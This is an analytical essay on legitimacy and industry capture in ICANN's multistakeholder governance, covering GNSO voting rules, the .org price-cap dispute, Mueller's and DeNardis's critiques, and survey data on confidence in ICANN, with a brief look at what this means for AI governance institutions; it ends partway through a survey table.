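# Legitimacy and industry capture in multistakeholder governance: the critiques of ICANN and their application to AI

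## What multistakeholder governance is and how ICANN came to represent it

Multistakeholder governance is a way of making rules on public matters in which at least two kinds of actor share authority. The actors may be states, intergovernmental bodies, firms or civil society, which includes charities, campaign groups and universities. The best-known case is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. Companies that run and sell domain names sit on the bodies that draft ICANN's policies, which bind those companies and, through them, their customers. Unlike laws passed by a parliament, these policies are not made by elected representatives, which raises the question of why anyone should obey rules that the regulated firms helped to write.

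The usual alternative is multilateral governance, in which only states decide. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, largely works this way. Companies can pay to join its study groups, but only its 193 member states can change its treaties. In *Multistakeholderism*, Raymond and DeNardis (2015) defined multistakeholder governance as requiring several classes of actor to take part and procedural rules to distribute authority among them, a condition they called polyarchy. Participants may have similar formal powers, as voters do, or different ones, as the branches of a government do. An arrangement in which one party commands and the rest obey does not qualify, however many participants it includes. Raymond and DeNardis therefore classified ICANN as multistakeholder but not the ITU. They also divided internet governance into 43 tasks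 and found that firms handle many of them alone, such as the private agreements by which network operators connect their networks. They concluded that much of internet governance is closer to industry self-regulation than to the multistakeholder model it claims to follow.

### Legitimacy, influence and capture

A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a justified right to make rules, and in the sociological sense if the people it affects believe it has that right. A body can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Assessing normative legitimacy requires an argument, while assessing sociological legitimacy requires a survey.

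For *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) interviewed 529 people active in internet governance in 2018 and 2019 and asked how much confidence they had in ICANN, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Staff averaged 3.11, board members 3.00, the volunteers and company representatives who take part in making policy 2.45, and informed outsiders 2.18. Confidence thus fell with distance from the centre of the organisation. In a separate survey of 860 political and social leaders, about half had no opinion of ICANN. Jongen and Scholte expected business to have more confidence in ICANN than other sectors did, given its power there, but the difference between the domain name industry (2.45) and civil society (2.39) was negligible. These figures are weak evidence of who gains from ICANN's decisions. They also come mostly from people who continued to take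 part, so the sample probably missed those who had given up on the process.

A body is captured when it regularly serves the firms it governs at the expense of the public it is meant to serve. Influence is weaker than capture and often harmless. If registrars warn that a draft rule would break their systems and the drafters change it, the registrars have had influence, but they may also have been right. To show capture, a critic needs to identify a series of outcomes that favour the governed firms, because a single win proves little. The critic also needs to show how the firms obtained those outcomes, such as through votes, money, control of information or stamina in meetings, since otherwise the pattern could be coincidence or good sense. Finally, the critic must show that someone else lost as a result, for example through higher prices or weaker protection.

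Concern about capture dates from ICANN's founding. In July 1999 the US Department of Commerce (1999) assured a congressional committee that it shared the goal of having ICANN's procedures protect "against capture by a self-interested faction".

### Names, the root and the power of contract

Computers on the internet use numerical addresses to find one another. The domain name system translates names that people can remember, such as example.org, into these numbers. Names form a hierarchy that reads from right to left. The last part, .org, is a top-level domain, and an organisation called a registry keeps the master list of every name that ends in it. VeriSign, an American company, is the registry for .com. Most people buy a name from a registrar, a retailer that checks that the name is available and has the registry add it to the list. The root zone, at the top of the hierarchy, is a file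 that lists every top-level domain and the servers responsible for it. A computer looking for example.org can query a root server to find the .org servers, then query one of those to find example.org.

There can be thousands of registrars and many registries, but the root has to be the same for everyone, so someone has to decide which top-level domains exist and who runs each one. If two organisations each published a root zone and gave .shop to different registries, the same address would lead some users to one site and some to another. This could have happened in the 1990s. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, mentioned rival systems such as AlterNIC and eDNS in its 1998 policy statement *Management of Internet Names and Addresses*, usually called the White Paper. These systems already offered their own top-level domains, though only a fraction of users could see them.

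ICANN's power comes from that position. It works by private contract, with no power to legislate and no treaty behind it. A company that wants to run a new generic domain (one that, unlike .uk or .de, belongs to no country) must sign an agreement with ICANN, and so must a registrar that wants to sell names in such domains. ICANN calls these firms the contracted parties. The contracts also extend ICANN's policies to the registrars' customers. Anyone who buys a .com name accepts, in the registrar's terms, ICANN's procedure for disputes with trademark owners.

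ICANN's board of directors takes the final decisions and its staff carries them out. Jongen and Scholte counted 386 employees in April 2020, in Los Angeles and eight other offices. Policy starts in three supporting organisations. One deals with numerical addresses, one deals with country domains, and the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy for domains such as .com. Registries and registrars each have their own group in the GNSO, alongside trademark owners, other businesses, internet service providers and non-commercial users, and its voting rules divide power among them. The supporting organisations, ICANN's other constituent groups and a nominating committee fill the seats on the board.

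Four committees advise the board. Two consist of technical experts, the At-Large Advisory Committee represents individual users, and the Governmental Advisory Committee represents governments. Raymond and DeNardis single out the last because the board must either adopt its formal advice or justify a refusal in writing, which is more than the other committees get. Even so, advising a private corporation is an unusual role for governments, which normally make the law.

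### From privatisation to "multistakeholder"

Before ICANN, Jon Postel, a computer scientist, was responsible for much of this work. He had begun keeping the list of names and addresses as a graduate student in Los Angeles and continued under contracts with the US Defense Department. A company, Network Solutions, registered names in .com under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. By 1997 customers were complaining that Network Solutions had no competitors, businesses wanted a more formal arrangement, and users outside the United States wanted a say. On 1 July 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the system. A draft plan of January 1998 drew more than 650 comments, and in June the White Paper settled on a new private nonprofit corporation, to be guided by stability, competition, representation and "private bottom-up coordination". NTIA specified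 that it was arranging the management of names and addresses, not setting out a system of internet governance.

No one called the plan multistakeholder at the time, either. The word in use at ICANN's founding was "privatization", according to a keynote by Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, published by the Internet Governance Project (2024). Mueller says "multistakeholder" came out of the UN summits of the 1990s and that ICANN's defenders adopted it only between 2002 and 2005. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, governments asked why a California nonprofit was making policy for the whole internet and why the United States alone supervised it. ICANN's defenders answered them with a term the UN already used.

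The summit did not quite accept it. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, had appointed a 40-member Working Group on Internet Governance, which produced what is still the standard definition in 2005. Under this definition, governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", govern the internet by developing and applying the shared principles, rules and procedures that shape it. The phrase about roles is important. In the Tunis Agenda, the summit's closing text, governments endorsed a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible" but reserved authority over public policy for themselves as "the sovereign right of States". They gave firms and civil society an "important role". Raymond and DeNardis observe that most members of the working group were senior government officials and that the United States did not take part, so the effort to define multistakeholder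 governance was arguably not multistakeholder.

American supervision lasted another eleven years. The White Paper had expected it to end by September 2000, but the Commerce Department kept its authority to approve changes to the root zone. Early in 2014, the US government announced that it would give up this role. Mueller attributes the change to a 2012 dispute over a UN telecommunications treaty, followed by Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance in 2013. The United States was resisting government control of the internet abroad while exercising some itself. It agreed to withdraw on the condition that no government-led or intergovernmental body took its place. *The crucial and contested global public good* describes this condition as a form of veto, and it meant that one government set the terms of ICANN's independence from governments. US oversight ended in October 2016, after two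 years of negotiation and with new powers for ICANN's participants to hold the board to account.

### The IETF and the Internet Governance Forum

The internet has more than one multistakeholder model, though people often speak of "the" model. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data, is older than ICANN and works quite differently. It began in 1986 and, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), opened to anyone interested within two years. It has no formal membership. People take part as individuals, on mailing lists and at meetings, and decide without votes, by "rough consensus and running code", meaning broad agreement plus software that works. Raymond and DeNardis note, however, that most participants have an employer with a stake in the result, often a large technology firm, and that taking part requires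 expertise, fluent English and money for travel. But the standards are voluntary. Firms adopt them so that their products work with other people's, and an industry can ignore a standard it dislikes, whereas a registry is bound by its contract with ICANN.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) makes no decisions. Governments created it at Tunis as a compromise after failing to agree on who should supervise ICANN. Under the Tunis Agenda, it has no oversight function and its proceedings are non-binding. It has met since 2006, and the UN General Assembly has now given it permanent status, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). A company that dominates an IGF session gets a hearing and perhaps some influence over what people discuss next, but it cannot set a rule there. The argument about capture therefore centres on ICANN, where participants'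 decisions end up in contracts.

In Jongen and Scholte's survey, ICANN insiders rated the IETF highest at 3.14, followed by ICANN at 2.54, the IGF at 2.02 and the intergovernmental ITU at 1.50. Informed outsiders, whom the researchers recruited from IGF regulars, also rated the IETF highest but ranked the IGF above ICANN.

### The case for the model

Some of the praise for ICANN comes from ICANN, which has spent heavily on promoting itself as an example. Its *Notable Achievements of the Multistakeholder Model of Internet Governance* (2024) credits the model with keeping internet bodies accountable to the global public and free of control by any single party, which critics dispute. Praise from people with less to gain is better evidence. At Tunis, governments that objected to American control recognised that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively". *The crucial and contested global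 public good* finds ICANN preferable to an intergovernmental body on transparency and accountability, but concedes that ICANN is not adequately democratic. Mueller, no admirer of the label, thinks the ICANN regime has an ugly and inefficient side but that "all the known alternatives seem worse". These judgements only compare ICANN with the alternatives, so one can accept them and still believe that the domain name industry gets too much of what it wants.

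Internet governance appeals to people designing AI institutions because it produced working global rules without a treaty or a world regulator. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for stronger controls on the most capable AI models and proposed exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supported the controls but was doubtful about the institution. Komaitis points out that the IETF, ICANN and the regional bodies that hand out numerical addresses each took on a narrow function, and that nobody designed the whole system. Internet security developed in the same way. After a self-replicating program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the network in 1988, response teams multiplied around different networks and countries, and from 1990 a common forum let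 them share what they learned. Komaitis wants national AI safety institutes, which test models and investigate incidents, to develop similarly, with companies supplying access and technical information and independent researchers checking their claims. Komaitis does not propose copying ICANN, because a few companies hold most of the computing power, money and expertise in AI, and governments may come to depend on the firms they regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds a doubt about scope, since ICANN's open deliberation has only had to deal with an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes".

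## Why taking part is not the same as deciding: the arguments of Mueller and DeNardis

Anyone can comment on a proposal before ICANN, but the board is free to ignore the comments. In *Public Participation in ICANN*, Palfrey, Chen and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Center studied how much the comments mattered. They collected about 100,000 messages that users had posted to ICANN's mailing lists and public forums by mid-2003, and for four decisions they compared opinion in the forums with what the board did. They read the comments and classed them as for, against or off-topic, using a random sample when there were more than 400.

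In 2002 VeriSign asked to sell places in a queue for .com and .net names that might expire. Leaving aside the heaviest posters, 205 of 252 sampled comments opposed the plan and 23 supported it. The council that made policy for generic domains also recommended refusal. ICANN's board approved the service anyway, saying users might benefit. In the same year ICANN's president proposed a plan to restructure the organisation. All 46 comments on it were hostile, but the board broadly followed the plan. The other two decisions attracted few comments, and opinion did not predict the result. One bidder to run .org had 18 comments in its favour and none against, but lost to a bidder with four for and two against that had done better in the technical evaluation.

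Palfrey and colleagues showed that the channel ICANN recommended first to ordinary users had little effect on these four decisions. This weak link between comments and decisions does not prove that the board chose badly, and they did not claim that it did. Forum users were a self-selected group, and the most active 1% wrote 35% of the posts. Registrars who stood to lose from VeriSign's queue had urged their supporters to comment. The study also left out the supporting organisations, which Palfrey and colleagues thought were probably the most effective way to take part.

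### Four kinds of accountability

Mueller (2009), in *ICANN, Inc.*, explained why an organisation would go to such trouble to collect opinions it need not follow by distinguishing four ways to hold an organisation to account. Direct accountability is the power to choose and remove the people in charge, as voters and shareholders do. Exit is the ability to leave for a competitor. External accountability comes from a court, regulator or other independent body that can reverse decisions or impose penalties. Voice is the chance to join the discussion and object.

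Voice is the weakest of these on its own because decision-makers can ignore it without consequence. Companies listen to complaints because customers can leave, and elected governments listen because voters can remove them. Even the IETF, which runs almost entirely on discussion, has to write standards that people want because nobody is obliged to adopt them.

In 2009 people had many opportunities to voice their views to ICANN but little power over its decisions. It had no members or shareholders to elect the board. Leaving would have meant building a rival root, which Mueller called the "nuclear option". An independent panel could review ICANN's decisions, but its rulings did not bind the board, and the head of the only company to have used the procedure put the cost at $5 million. The board could also change most of ICANN's rules itself, and staff negotiated the details of contracts privately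 with the companies concerned.

Mueller argues that participation took the place of the kinds of accountability ICANN lacks. Comment periods and advisory committees let ICANN claim that the public helped make its policies, which weakens the demand for elections or binding appeals. People who object to a policy are invited to help write the next one, but the board and staff design the channels for participation and decide what to do with the results.

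Mueller thought this was the likely course for a board that had almost complete legal authority, wanted to keep its independence and had promised to make policy from the bottom up. He did not accuse ICANN of planning it. He also partly accepted a more innocent explanation, that external accountability is hard to arrange for a global body. A single country's regulator would lack legitimacy elsewhere, and a treaty would take years to negotiate. The theory therefore depends on whether ICANN actually gave up stronger forms of accountability as it added participation.

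### Three reforms, and the powers of 2016

The clearest case is the end of public elections. In 1998 the Commerce Department required ICANN to develop a membership that would elect half its board. In 2000 ICANN held a worldwide online vote for five seats, and more than 75,000 people registered. Two years later the board replaced the elections with the At-Large Advisory Committee, 15 people who speak for individual users, and a Nominating Committee, which chooses directors in private. Each committee appointed some of the other's members. The regional associations beneath the advisory committee admitted only organisations, not individuals, and by 2009 they had 82 members worldwide. Mueller compared the system to a company union, a workers' association that the employer controls, because ICANN's staff managed it and ICANN paid for representatives to attend its meetings.

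The second reform concerned the GNSO's council, where registries and registrars held 12 of the 27 votes and non-commercial users held three. Three business groups (trademark owners, commercial users and internet service providers) held nine and voted together more than 90% of the time. In 2006, London School of Economics consultants hired by ICANN recommended merging the three groups. The board's eventual plan gave non-commercial users six seats instead of three, and the business groups lobbied against it. In July 2009 the board declared the non-commercial users "not sufficiently representative", let them elect three of their six members and appointed the other three itself for at least two years. Its appointees included the president of an association of large corporate telecommunications customers and a trademark lawyer from the American Red Cross.

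Mueller reports that board members privately admitted doing this to placate business. That claim needs confirmation from another source, because he took part in ICANN's disputes as well as studying them, but the appointments are documented. The episode is better evidence of the board's power over a weak group than of capture by the domain name industry, since it mainly benefited trademark owners and other businesses.

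The third reform loosened American supervision. In September 2009 ICANN and the Commerce Department replaced one of their oversight agreements with the Affirmation of Commitments, under which panels would review ICANN's performance every three years. The chair of the Governmental Advisory Committee and ICANN's chair or president would pick the panel members, largely from the groups under review. The board had to act on the panels' recommendations within six months but did not have to accept them. The committee's chair proposed broadcasting the panels' meetings live so that the whole community could take part. Mueller objected that ICANN had replaced an external check with another opportunity to watch and comment, though he did not want a single government to keep supervising it.

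Two of Mueller's findings no longer hold in full. When American oversight ended in October 2016, ICANN adopted bylaws that allow five of its constituent groups, acting together, to reject a budget or remove any or all of the directors. The groups include the GNSO and the committees that represent governments and individual users. The bylaws also made the rulings of independent review panels binding. These changes gave ICANN some direct accountability and strengthened its external accountability. In the Internet Governance Project's *The debate over multistakeholderism* (2024), Mueller describes ICANN as "now accountable to its community" and its policymaking as flawed but much improved.

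There is still only one root, so leaving ICANN's system is as hard as before. The public elections have not returned either. The new powers belong to people and firms that were already organised inside ICANN. Someone who merely owns a domain name can still take part in discussions but cannot vote.

### Mueller's case against state control

Mueller opposes government regulation of the internet. His book *Networks and States* (2010) argued that the internet crosses borders and that whoever governs it may have to organise across borders too. Marjory Blumenthal's review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Who should govern the Internet?* (2012), calls his approach "utopian populism". Mueller puts individual rights first, so a state's authority has to yield to the right to communicate. He regards any concession to states as dangerous, because a government allowed to apply its own law to the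 internet will try to impose local taboos on the whole network. He objected to American control of ICANN on the same principle.

Blumenthal valued the book's account of international institutions but found it weak on public safety. In her reading, Mueller treated concern about internet security as an overreaction, thought lessons from fighting spam would largely address it, and dismissed efforts to protect children. This is a serious gap in the argument, since the case for state power is strongest on crime and child protection.

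Mueller championed multistakeholderism by name in 2010 but had rejected the word by 2024, though his view of who should govern had hardly changed. In a keynote at a conference in The Hague that year, published by the Internet Governance Project, he argued that any organisation can invite many participants and call itself multistakeholder, whether it shares authority with them or only consults them. The label also implies that everyone has a reason to cooperate, when the purpose of rules is to settle conflicts between people who may have none. Mueller prefers the term "governance by non-state actors", which makes clear who has the final say. It fits ICANN, because governments only advise it, but not a UN negotiation in which companies and campaigners may speak.

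Alexander Klimburg, a senior fellow at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, replied in *The Internet's Two Bodies*, published on CircleID. He pointed out that the White Paper had talked of working with all stakeholders, even if it never used the word "multistakeholder". He also accused Mueller of treating voting rights as the only measure of power, when theorists of deliberative democracy hold that discussion can also make a decision legitimate. Mueller responded that people need either real authority or decision-makers who are accountable to someone, such as an independent review panel. Mueller, who had spent two decades giving his opinion to internet bodies, wrote, "Participation without accountability is easily abused, and often meaningless".

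VeriSign's queue shows how the two views differ. ICANN's board heard reasoned objections from the public and from its own policy council, acknowledged them and gave a reason for going ahead. A believer in deliberation might accept this as a fair process with a disappointing result. Mueller would ask what the objectors could have done if the board had given no reason.

A second reply, CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents*, was mainly about strategy. Klimburg argued that governments "cannot be wished away" and that internet bodies must attend intergovernmental talks even when they dislike the agenda, as the Red Cross does to defend humanitarian law. Most states now accept the word "multistakeholder", so abandoning it would leave governments free to redefine it. That may be good tactics, but it does not answer Mueller's complaint that the word does not distinguish a body that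 shares power from one that only consults.

### DeNardis and the decisions companies make alone

Companies govern much of the internet without a forum in which others can take part. Laura DeNardis made this case in her 2014 book *The Global War for Internet Governance* and in a public talk of the same title (DeNardis and Myers). Private firms own most of the internet's main networks, and social media companies write the rules on privacy, bullying and hate speech. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, financial companies cut off the flow of money to it. Governments still enforce competition law and prosecute identity theft, but they also ask companies to delete posts or hand over information about users, which DeNardis calls delegated censorship and delegated surveillance. Such decisions can affect speech and privacy as much as a law does, yet users usually take part only by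 agreeing to a company's terms.

This definition of governance arguably covers too much. It includes writing a technical standard, repairing faulty software and removing an abusive post, though many engineers would call the first two engineering. When the Egyptian government shut down the internet in 2011, it also cut off mobile phones, so the episode was as much about state power over telecommunications as about the internet. A broad definition makes private rule look more extensive and could lead politicians to expect ICANN or the IETF to solve problems outside their power. A narrower definition would considerably shorten DeNardis's list but still include a platform's rules on hate speech, because they settle a public question for millions of people.

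If companies, states and mixed bodies all govern parts of the internet, it makes little sense to demand the same arrangement everywhere. In *Thinking Clearly about Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, DeNardis and Raymond (2013) argued that multistakeholderism is one possible means to ends such as security, stability and openness, and has no value in itself. The right form of governance depends on the task, since some tasks suit private firms, some suit governments or treaties, and some need several kinds of actor.

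DeNardis and Raymond also warned that repressive governments can promote a formal, top-down version of multistakeholder governance to gain power over matters they never controlled, and that established companies can use it to keep out newcomers or "preserve incumbent market advantage". They presented the danger from companies as a possibility and did not document a case.

In a 2015 paper, Raymond and DeNardis classify multistakeholder bodies by who takes part and how they share authority. They distinguish four classes of actor: states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society. A multistakeholder body needs at least two of these, which allows 11 combinations. Authority is either homogeneous, when participants have similar formal powers, or heterogeneous, when their powers differ, which gives 22 types in total. ICANN has all four classes and is heterogeneous, since a government's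 formal advice carries different weight from a registrar's vote. The IETF has states, firms and civil society and is homogeneous, since its rules give no participant special powers.

The classification records only formal powers, so it misses informal influence. An engineer with a strong reputation, for example, can sway the IETF without holding any office. It also groups bodies by how they divide authority, regardless of how much they have. ICANN therefore shares its type with the UN Global Compact, a set of principles on responsible business that companies adopt voluntarily and no one can enforce, even though ICANN has a great deal of authority and the Compact has almost none.

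### Who should be deciding at all

Giving participants real power would satisfy Mueller, but not critics who think the participants are the wrong people to have it. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, makes this objection in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018). An intergovernmental body has at least an indirect link to citizens through their governments. In a multistakeholder body, the organisers decide which groups count as stakeholders, and the people a representative claims to speak for may have had no part in the choice. Fairer voting or better appeals inside the body would not solve this problem.

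Karl Auerbach, whom North American users elected to ICANN's board in 2000, reaches a similar conclusion. Commenting on Klimburg's second article, he called stakeholderism "merely a nice word for oligarchy". Auerbach could claim a place in several stakeholder groups because he owns intellectual property, runs a business and works in internet technology, but most people have a place in none. He would let experts and companies give evidence but count only the votes of individuals or their chosen representatives. Klimburg answered that several European democracies have long traditions of bargaining between organised groups and are no less democratic than the United States. The comparison is limited, because those countries also have elected parliaments that can overrule the bargain.

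Mueller accepts unelected participants because there is no global electorate. *ICANN, Inc.* treats civil society as a stand-in for the world's public and holds that, without it, business and government would make deals to suit themselves. He thinks states do not adequately represent the public interest in global bodies. Gleckman's objection is strongest where governments are democratic, but a global body must also deal with undemocratic governments, for which the objection is weakest.

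*Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, sets four tests for judging such bodies, none of which requires an election. The body should hear from everyone with a significant interest in the problem or its solutions. It should balance their power so that they can agree on policies in the public interest. The body and its participants should be accountable to each other, the body for its authority and the participants for their claim to take part. Taking part should lead to a decision, either in the body itself or in another that it formally feeds into.

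The tests do not require that all participants have equal weight. A company such as Facebook, which makes money from personal data, should be able to speak on privacy standards but not prevail over governments and civil society. ICANN does well on the fourth test because its participants make policy directly, but it has more difficulty with the second. It sorts participants into fixed groups and leaves the final decision to a board, a design the article describes as the most common and the more "vulnerable to capture". Powerful participants who shape the groups and voting rules at the start can use the resulting advantage to protect those rules later.

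## How registries and registrars gain influence over ICANN

Registries and registrars have three kinds of influence over ICANN. They vote on its policies, and this influence is the easiest to measure. They also negotiate contracts with its staff and can afford to send people to its meetings year after year.

### Votes on the GNSO Council

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) divide the GNSO's council into two houses. In the Contracted Parties House, the registries as a group have three votes, the registrars as a group have three, and a member chosen by ICANN's Nominating Committee has one. The Non-Contracted Parties House has 13 votes: six for the three business groups, six for non-commercial users and one for another Nominating Committee member. An ordinary motion needs a majority in each house.

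Contracted parties share seven of the 20 votes on the GNSO Council, or 35%, but their house counts as much as the non-contracted house, which has 13. A contracted councillor's vote therefore carries about 1.9 times the weight of a non-contracted councillor's. Four contracted councillors can block a motion by voting no or abstaining, because the remaining three are not a majority of their house. Blocking a motion in the non-contracted house takes seven councillors.

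Some decisions need a supermajority, which means two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. These include new obligations on registries and registrars, wherever their contracts treat a two-thirds council vote as proof of consensus. In whole votes, the thresholds are:

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Start policy work within the GNSO's scope | 3 contracted and 5 non-contracted, or 5 contracted alone, or 9 non-contracted alone |
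| Pass an ordinary motion | 4 contracted and 7 non-contracted |
| Reach a supermajority | 5 contracted and 9 non-contracted, or 6 and 7, or 4 and 10 |

If everyone else votes yes, it still takes at least four contracted or seven non-contracted councillors to prevent a supermajority. The registries and registrars each have fewer than four votes, so each group needs help from the other or from the appointee. The GNSO Council's *Motion Recorder* (2025) records a close vote on 13 November 2025 on how to protect the names of international organisations when companies apply for new top-level domains. All 13 non-contracted councillors voted yes. In the contracted house, four councillors voted yes and the three registrars abstained. The motion passed, but one more abstention in that house would have defeated it.

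The contracted parties' veto on the council is most useful to them when they already like the rules, because blocking a motion leaves the rules unchanged. They still need seven votes from the other house to pass a policy, and they cannot keep a subject off the agenda if nine non-contracted councillors want to discuss it. On the council that Mueller criticised in 2009, they held 12 of 27 votes and could be outvoted on ordinary motions. They now have a smaller share of the votes, but they can block those motions because they vote as a separate house. Each house also chooses one member of ICANN's board, so the seven contracted councillors choose as many directors as the 13 in the other house.

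### How .org lost its price cap

Registries can bypass the council through contract negotiations. ICANN's staff negotiate each registry's agreement with that registry, and the agreement may set terms, such as prices, that affect everyone who owns a domain name.

Public Interest Registry, a Pennsylvania nonprofit, runs .org. Its 2013 contract capped the wholesale price registrars pay for each name at $8.25 until the end of that year and allowed increases of up to 10% a year afterwards. The contracts for .info and .biz had the same cap. More than 1,200 newer domains had none, because ICANN's standard contract for the expansion it launched in 2012 did not include one. Dennis Carlton, an economist ICANN hired in 2009, had concluded that price controls on new domains were unlikely to benefit consumers much.

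The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022) describes the renewal talks for the three older contracts, which began in May 2018 and took place mostly by telephone. At a workshop in January 2019, staff told the board that they planned to move all three domains to the standard contract. There are no minutes of the workshop, and the board did not intervene. The public could first comment on 18 March, when staff published ICANN's *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement* (2019), and had until 29 April to do so.

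ICANN's *Second quarter 2019 Archives by date* (2019) lists 3,326 messages about .org. The Internet Commerce Association reported on CircleID (2020) that 98.1% of the comments opposed the new terms. The association, which represents people who buy domain names as investments, had money at stake and organised much of the response. At least 700 comments came through its form-letter tool, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. ICANN's Ombudsman, who reviews complaints about the organisation, called many of the comments "more akin to spam" (Murphy, 2019, *org price cap complaints more like "spam" says Ombudsman*).

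Excluding those 700 would still leave about 2,600 comments, nearly all of them hostile. Many came from nonprofits worried about their own costs, and CircleID's *What Is the Purpose of ICANN's Comment Periods* (2019) suggests that the National Council of Nonprofits, with 25,000 member organisations, had mobilised them. ICANN's own group for non-commercial users, the NCSG, also objected. In *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement*, it praised Public Interest Registry but called the loss of the cap "potentially troubling".

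ICANN's staff replied that the community had already considered price controls when it developed the standard contract. According to BTW Media, that contract has other protections, requiring a registry to give notice of a price rise and letting owners renew for up to ten years before it takes effect. On 1 May the registry's chief executive, Jonathan Nevett, promised the board not to raise prices "exorbitantly". Staff briefed the board again in private in June, and ICANN signed the three contracts on 30 June without a formal board decision.

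Namecheap, a registrar that buys .org names wholesale, asked the ICANN board to reconsider. The board refused in November, and Namecheap took the case to independent review in February 2020. By then, a proposed deal could have given a for-profit company control of Public Interest Registry, and the new owner might have changed prices, but the deal fell through.

### What the independent review changed

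The panel ruled in December 2022 that ICANN had broken its own rules. Staff had made a policy decision that belonged to the board, and had not made it openly. They had failed to address comments about .org's market power and the cost to an organisation of moving to another domain. ICANN had also neglected procedures meant to ensure that it acts for the internet community as a whole. But the panel rejected Namecheap's claim of discrimination and found that its challenge to the .biz contract came too late.

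The ruling did not bring back the price cap. Although the 2016 reforms made panel rulings binding, a panel can only declare that ICANN has broken its rules and recommend a remedy. This panel described the violations as "procedural rather than substantive", and its suggestions included having an economist study whether .org and .info had enough market power to need price controls.

ICANN hired Gregory Leonard of Charles River Associates, a consulting firm. A board paper by ICANN (2024) summarises his conclusion that neither .org nor .info had "substantial and durable market power". Both had lost registrations while competing domains grew. In the four years after the price caps ended, .org's price had not risen, and .info's had risen no more than the old cap would have allowed. Namecheap replied that Leonard had not estimated how demand responds to price. It also suggested that the registries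 were waiting for the case to end before charging more. That objection to the price evidence is reasonable, because a registry has a reason to avoid raising prices during a dispute over whether to cap them.

In November 2024 the board left prices uncapped in both contracts. A California court confirmed the panel's findings in February 2025, but in July it declined to order ICANN to discuss caps with the registries because ICANN had already considered the panel's recommendations. The price of .org was still the same then as in 2019, according to *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* (Murphy, 2025). The company that runs .info had raised its price every year, from $10.84 to $19, slightly less than the $19.20 that a 10% annual cap would have allowed after six increases.

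The case supports part of the charge of capture. In private talks, two registries gained the freedom to raise prices despite overwhelming public opposition, and ICANN did not change the contracts even after losing the review. But owners of .org and .info names have so far lost only a safeguard against price increases, not money. The contracted parties were also divided, because registrars pay the prices that registries charge. That is why a registrar brought the case. ICANN's staff may have agreed to the change more because they preferred uniform contracts and distrusted price controls than because the registries had any power over them.

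A similar dispute followed over .com. VeriSign had been charging $7.85 a name since 2012. In 2018 it persuaded the US government to let it raise the price by 7% in four of the contract's six years, and after a year of talks ICANN agreed to amend the contract. A public comment period in early 2020 drew almost 9,000 responses, which Domain Incite described as overwhelmingly opposed. Again a registry gained pricing power despite public opposition, but this time the US government had approved the increases before ICANN did, so the case is weaker evidence of registries' influence over ICANN.

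### Fees and staying power

ICANN gets nearly all of its income from the firms it oversees. Registries and registrars pay it fees under their contracts, mostly for each name that someone registers, renews or transfers. ICANN therefore earns more when people buy more names, but it does not gain directly from higher prices and could lose money if higher prices put buyers off. The firms cannot easily threaten to withhold the fees, because a registry that stopped paying would risk its place in the root. Financial dependence is a good reason to watch for favouritism, but it does not explain the price-cap decision very well.

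Registries and registrars may gain more influence from the time they can devote to ICANN's policy work than from the fees they pay it. Afnic's *ICANN* (2022) points out that companies with a direct economic interest can pay for "permanent" representatives in the working groups that draft policy, while volunteers cannot attend as often. Because the groups decide by consensus, people who know what they want and attend every discussion usually prevail over those who do not. Afnic runs France's .fr domain, so this is a registry's own account of how the system favours firms like it, but it gives no figures.

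The bylaws limit how far one company can dominate the council. Councillors serve two-year terms, normally no more than two in a row, and no company may have two employees on the council at once. Working groups are more exposed to domination, since a group can settle most of a policy before councillors vote on it. ICANN is allowed but not required to pay for GNSO participants to travel to meetings, which matters more to a volunteer than to a company's lobbyist.

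The effect is hard to measure from attendance. Jongen and Scholte report that Europeans and North Americans make up a large majority at ICANN meetings, but in a head count, someone who visits for a day counts the same as someone who has spent two years drafting a policy. All 20 voting members of the council, including the six from the non-commercial group, attended its meeting of 13 November 2025. So if companies have an advantage because they can stay involved for longer, it probably lies in the months of drafting before a vote.

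At the same meeting, council members disagreed about who should draft a planned policy on domain name abuse, according to the minutes (GNSO Council, 2025). Prudence Malinki, a registrar, wanted as many registrars as possible in the working groups because the rules would affect different business models differently. Anne Aikman-Scalese, the council's non-voting member, feared that if each stakeholder group chose representatives, the groups would pick experienced people and leave newcomers out. Samantha Demetriou, who represents registries, answered that newcomers could still observe and that representatives had a duty to consult their members.

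### What confidence in ICANN can and cannot show

If the domain name industry had captured ICANN, one might expect other participants to have noticed. The best evidence of what those participants think comes from Jongen and Scholte's surveys, which included 467 insiders and 62 informed outsiders.

| Group | People surveyed | Response rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 30 | 100% | 3.00 out of 4 |
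| Staff | 132 | 72.5% | 3.11 out of 4 |
| Participants in policymaking | 305 | 41.2% | 2.45 out of 4 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 34.4% | 2.18 out of 4 |
| Political and social leaders | 860 | 31.8% | 1.70 out of 3 |

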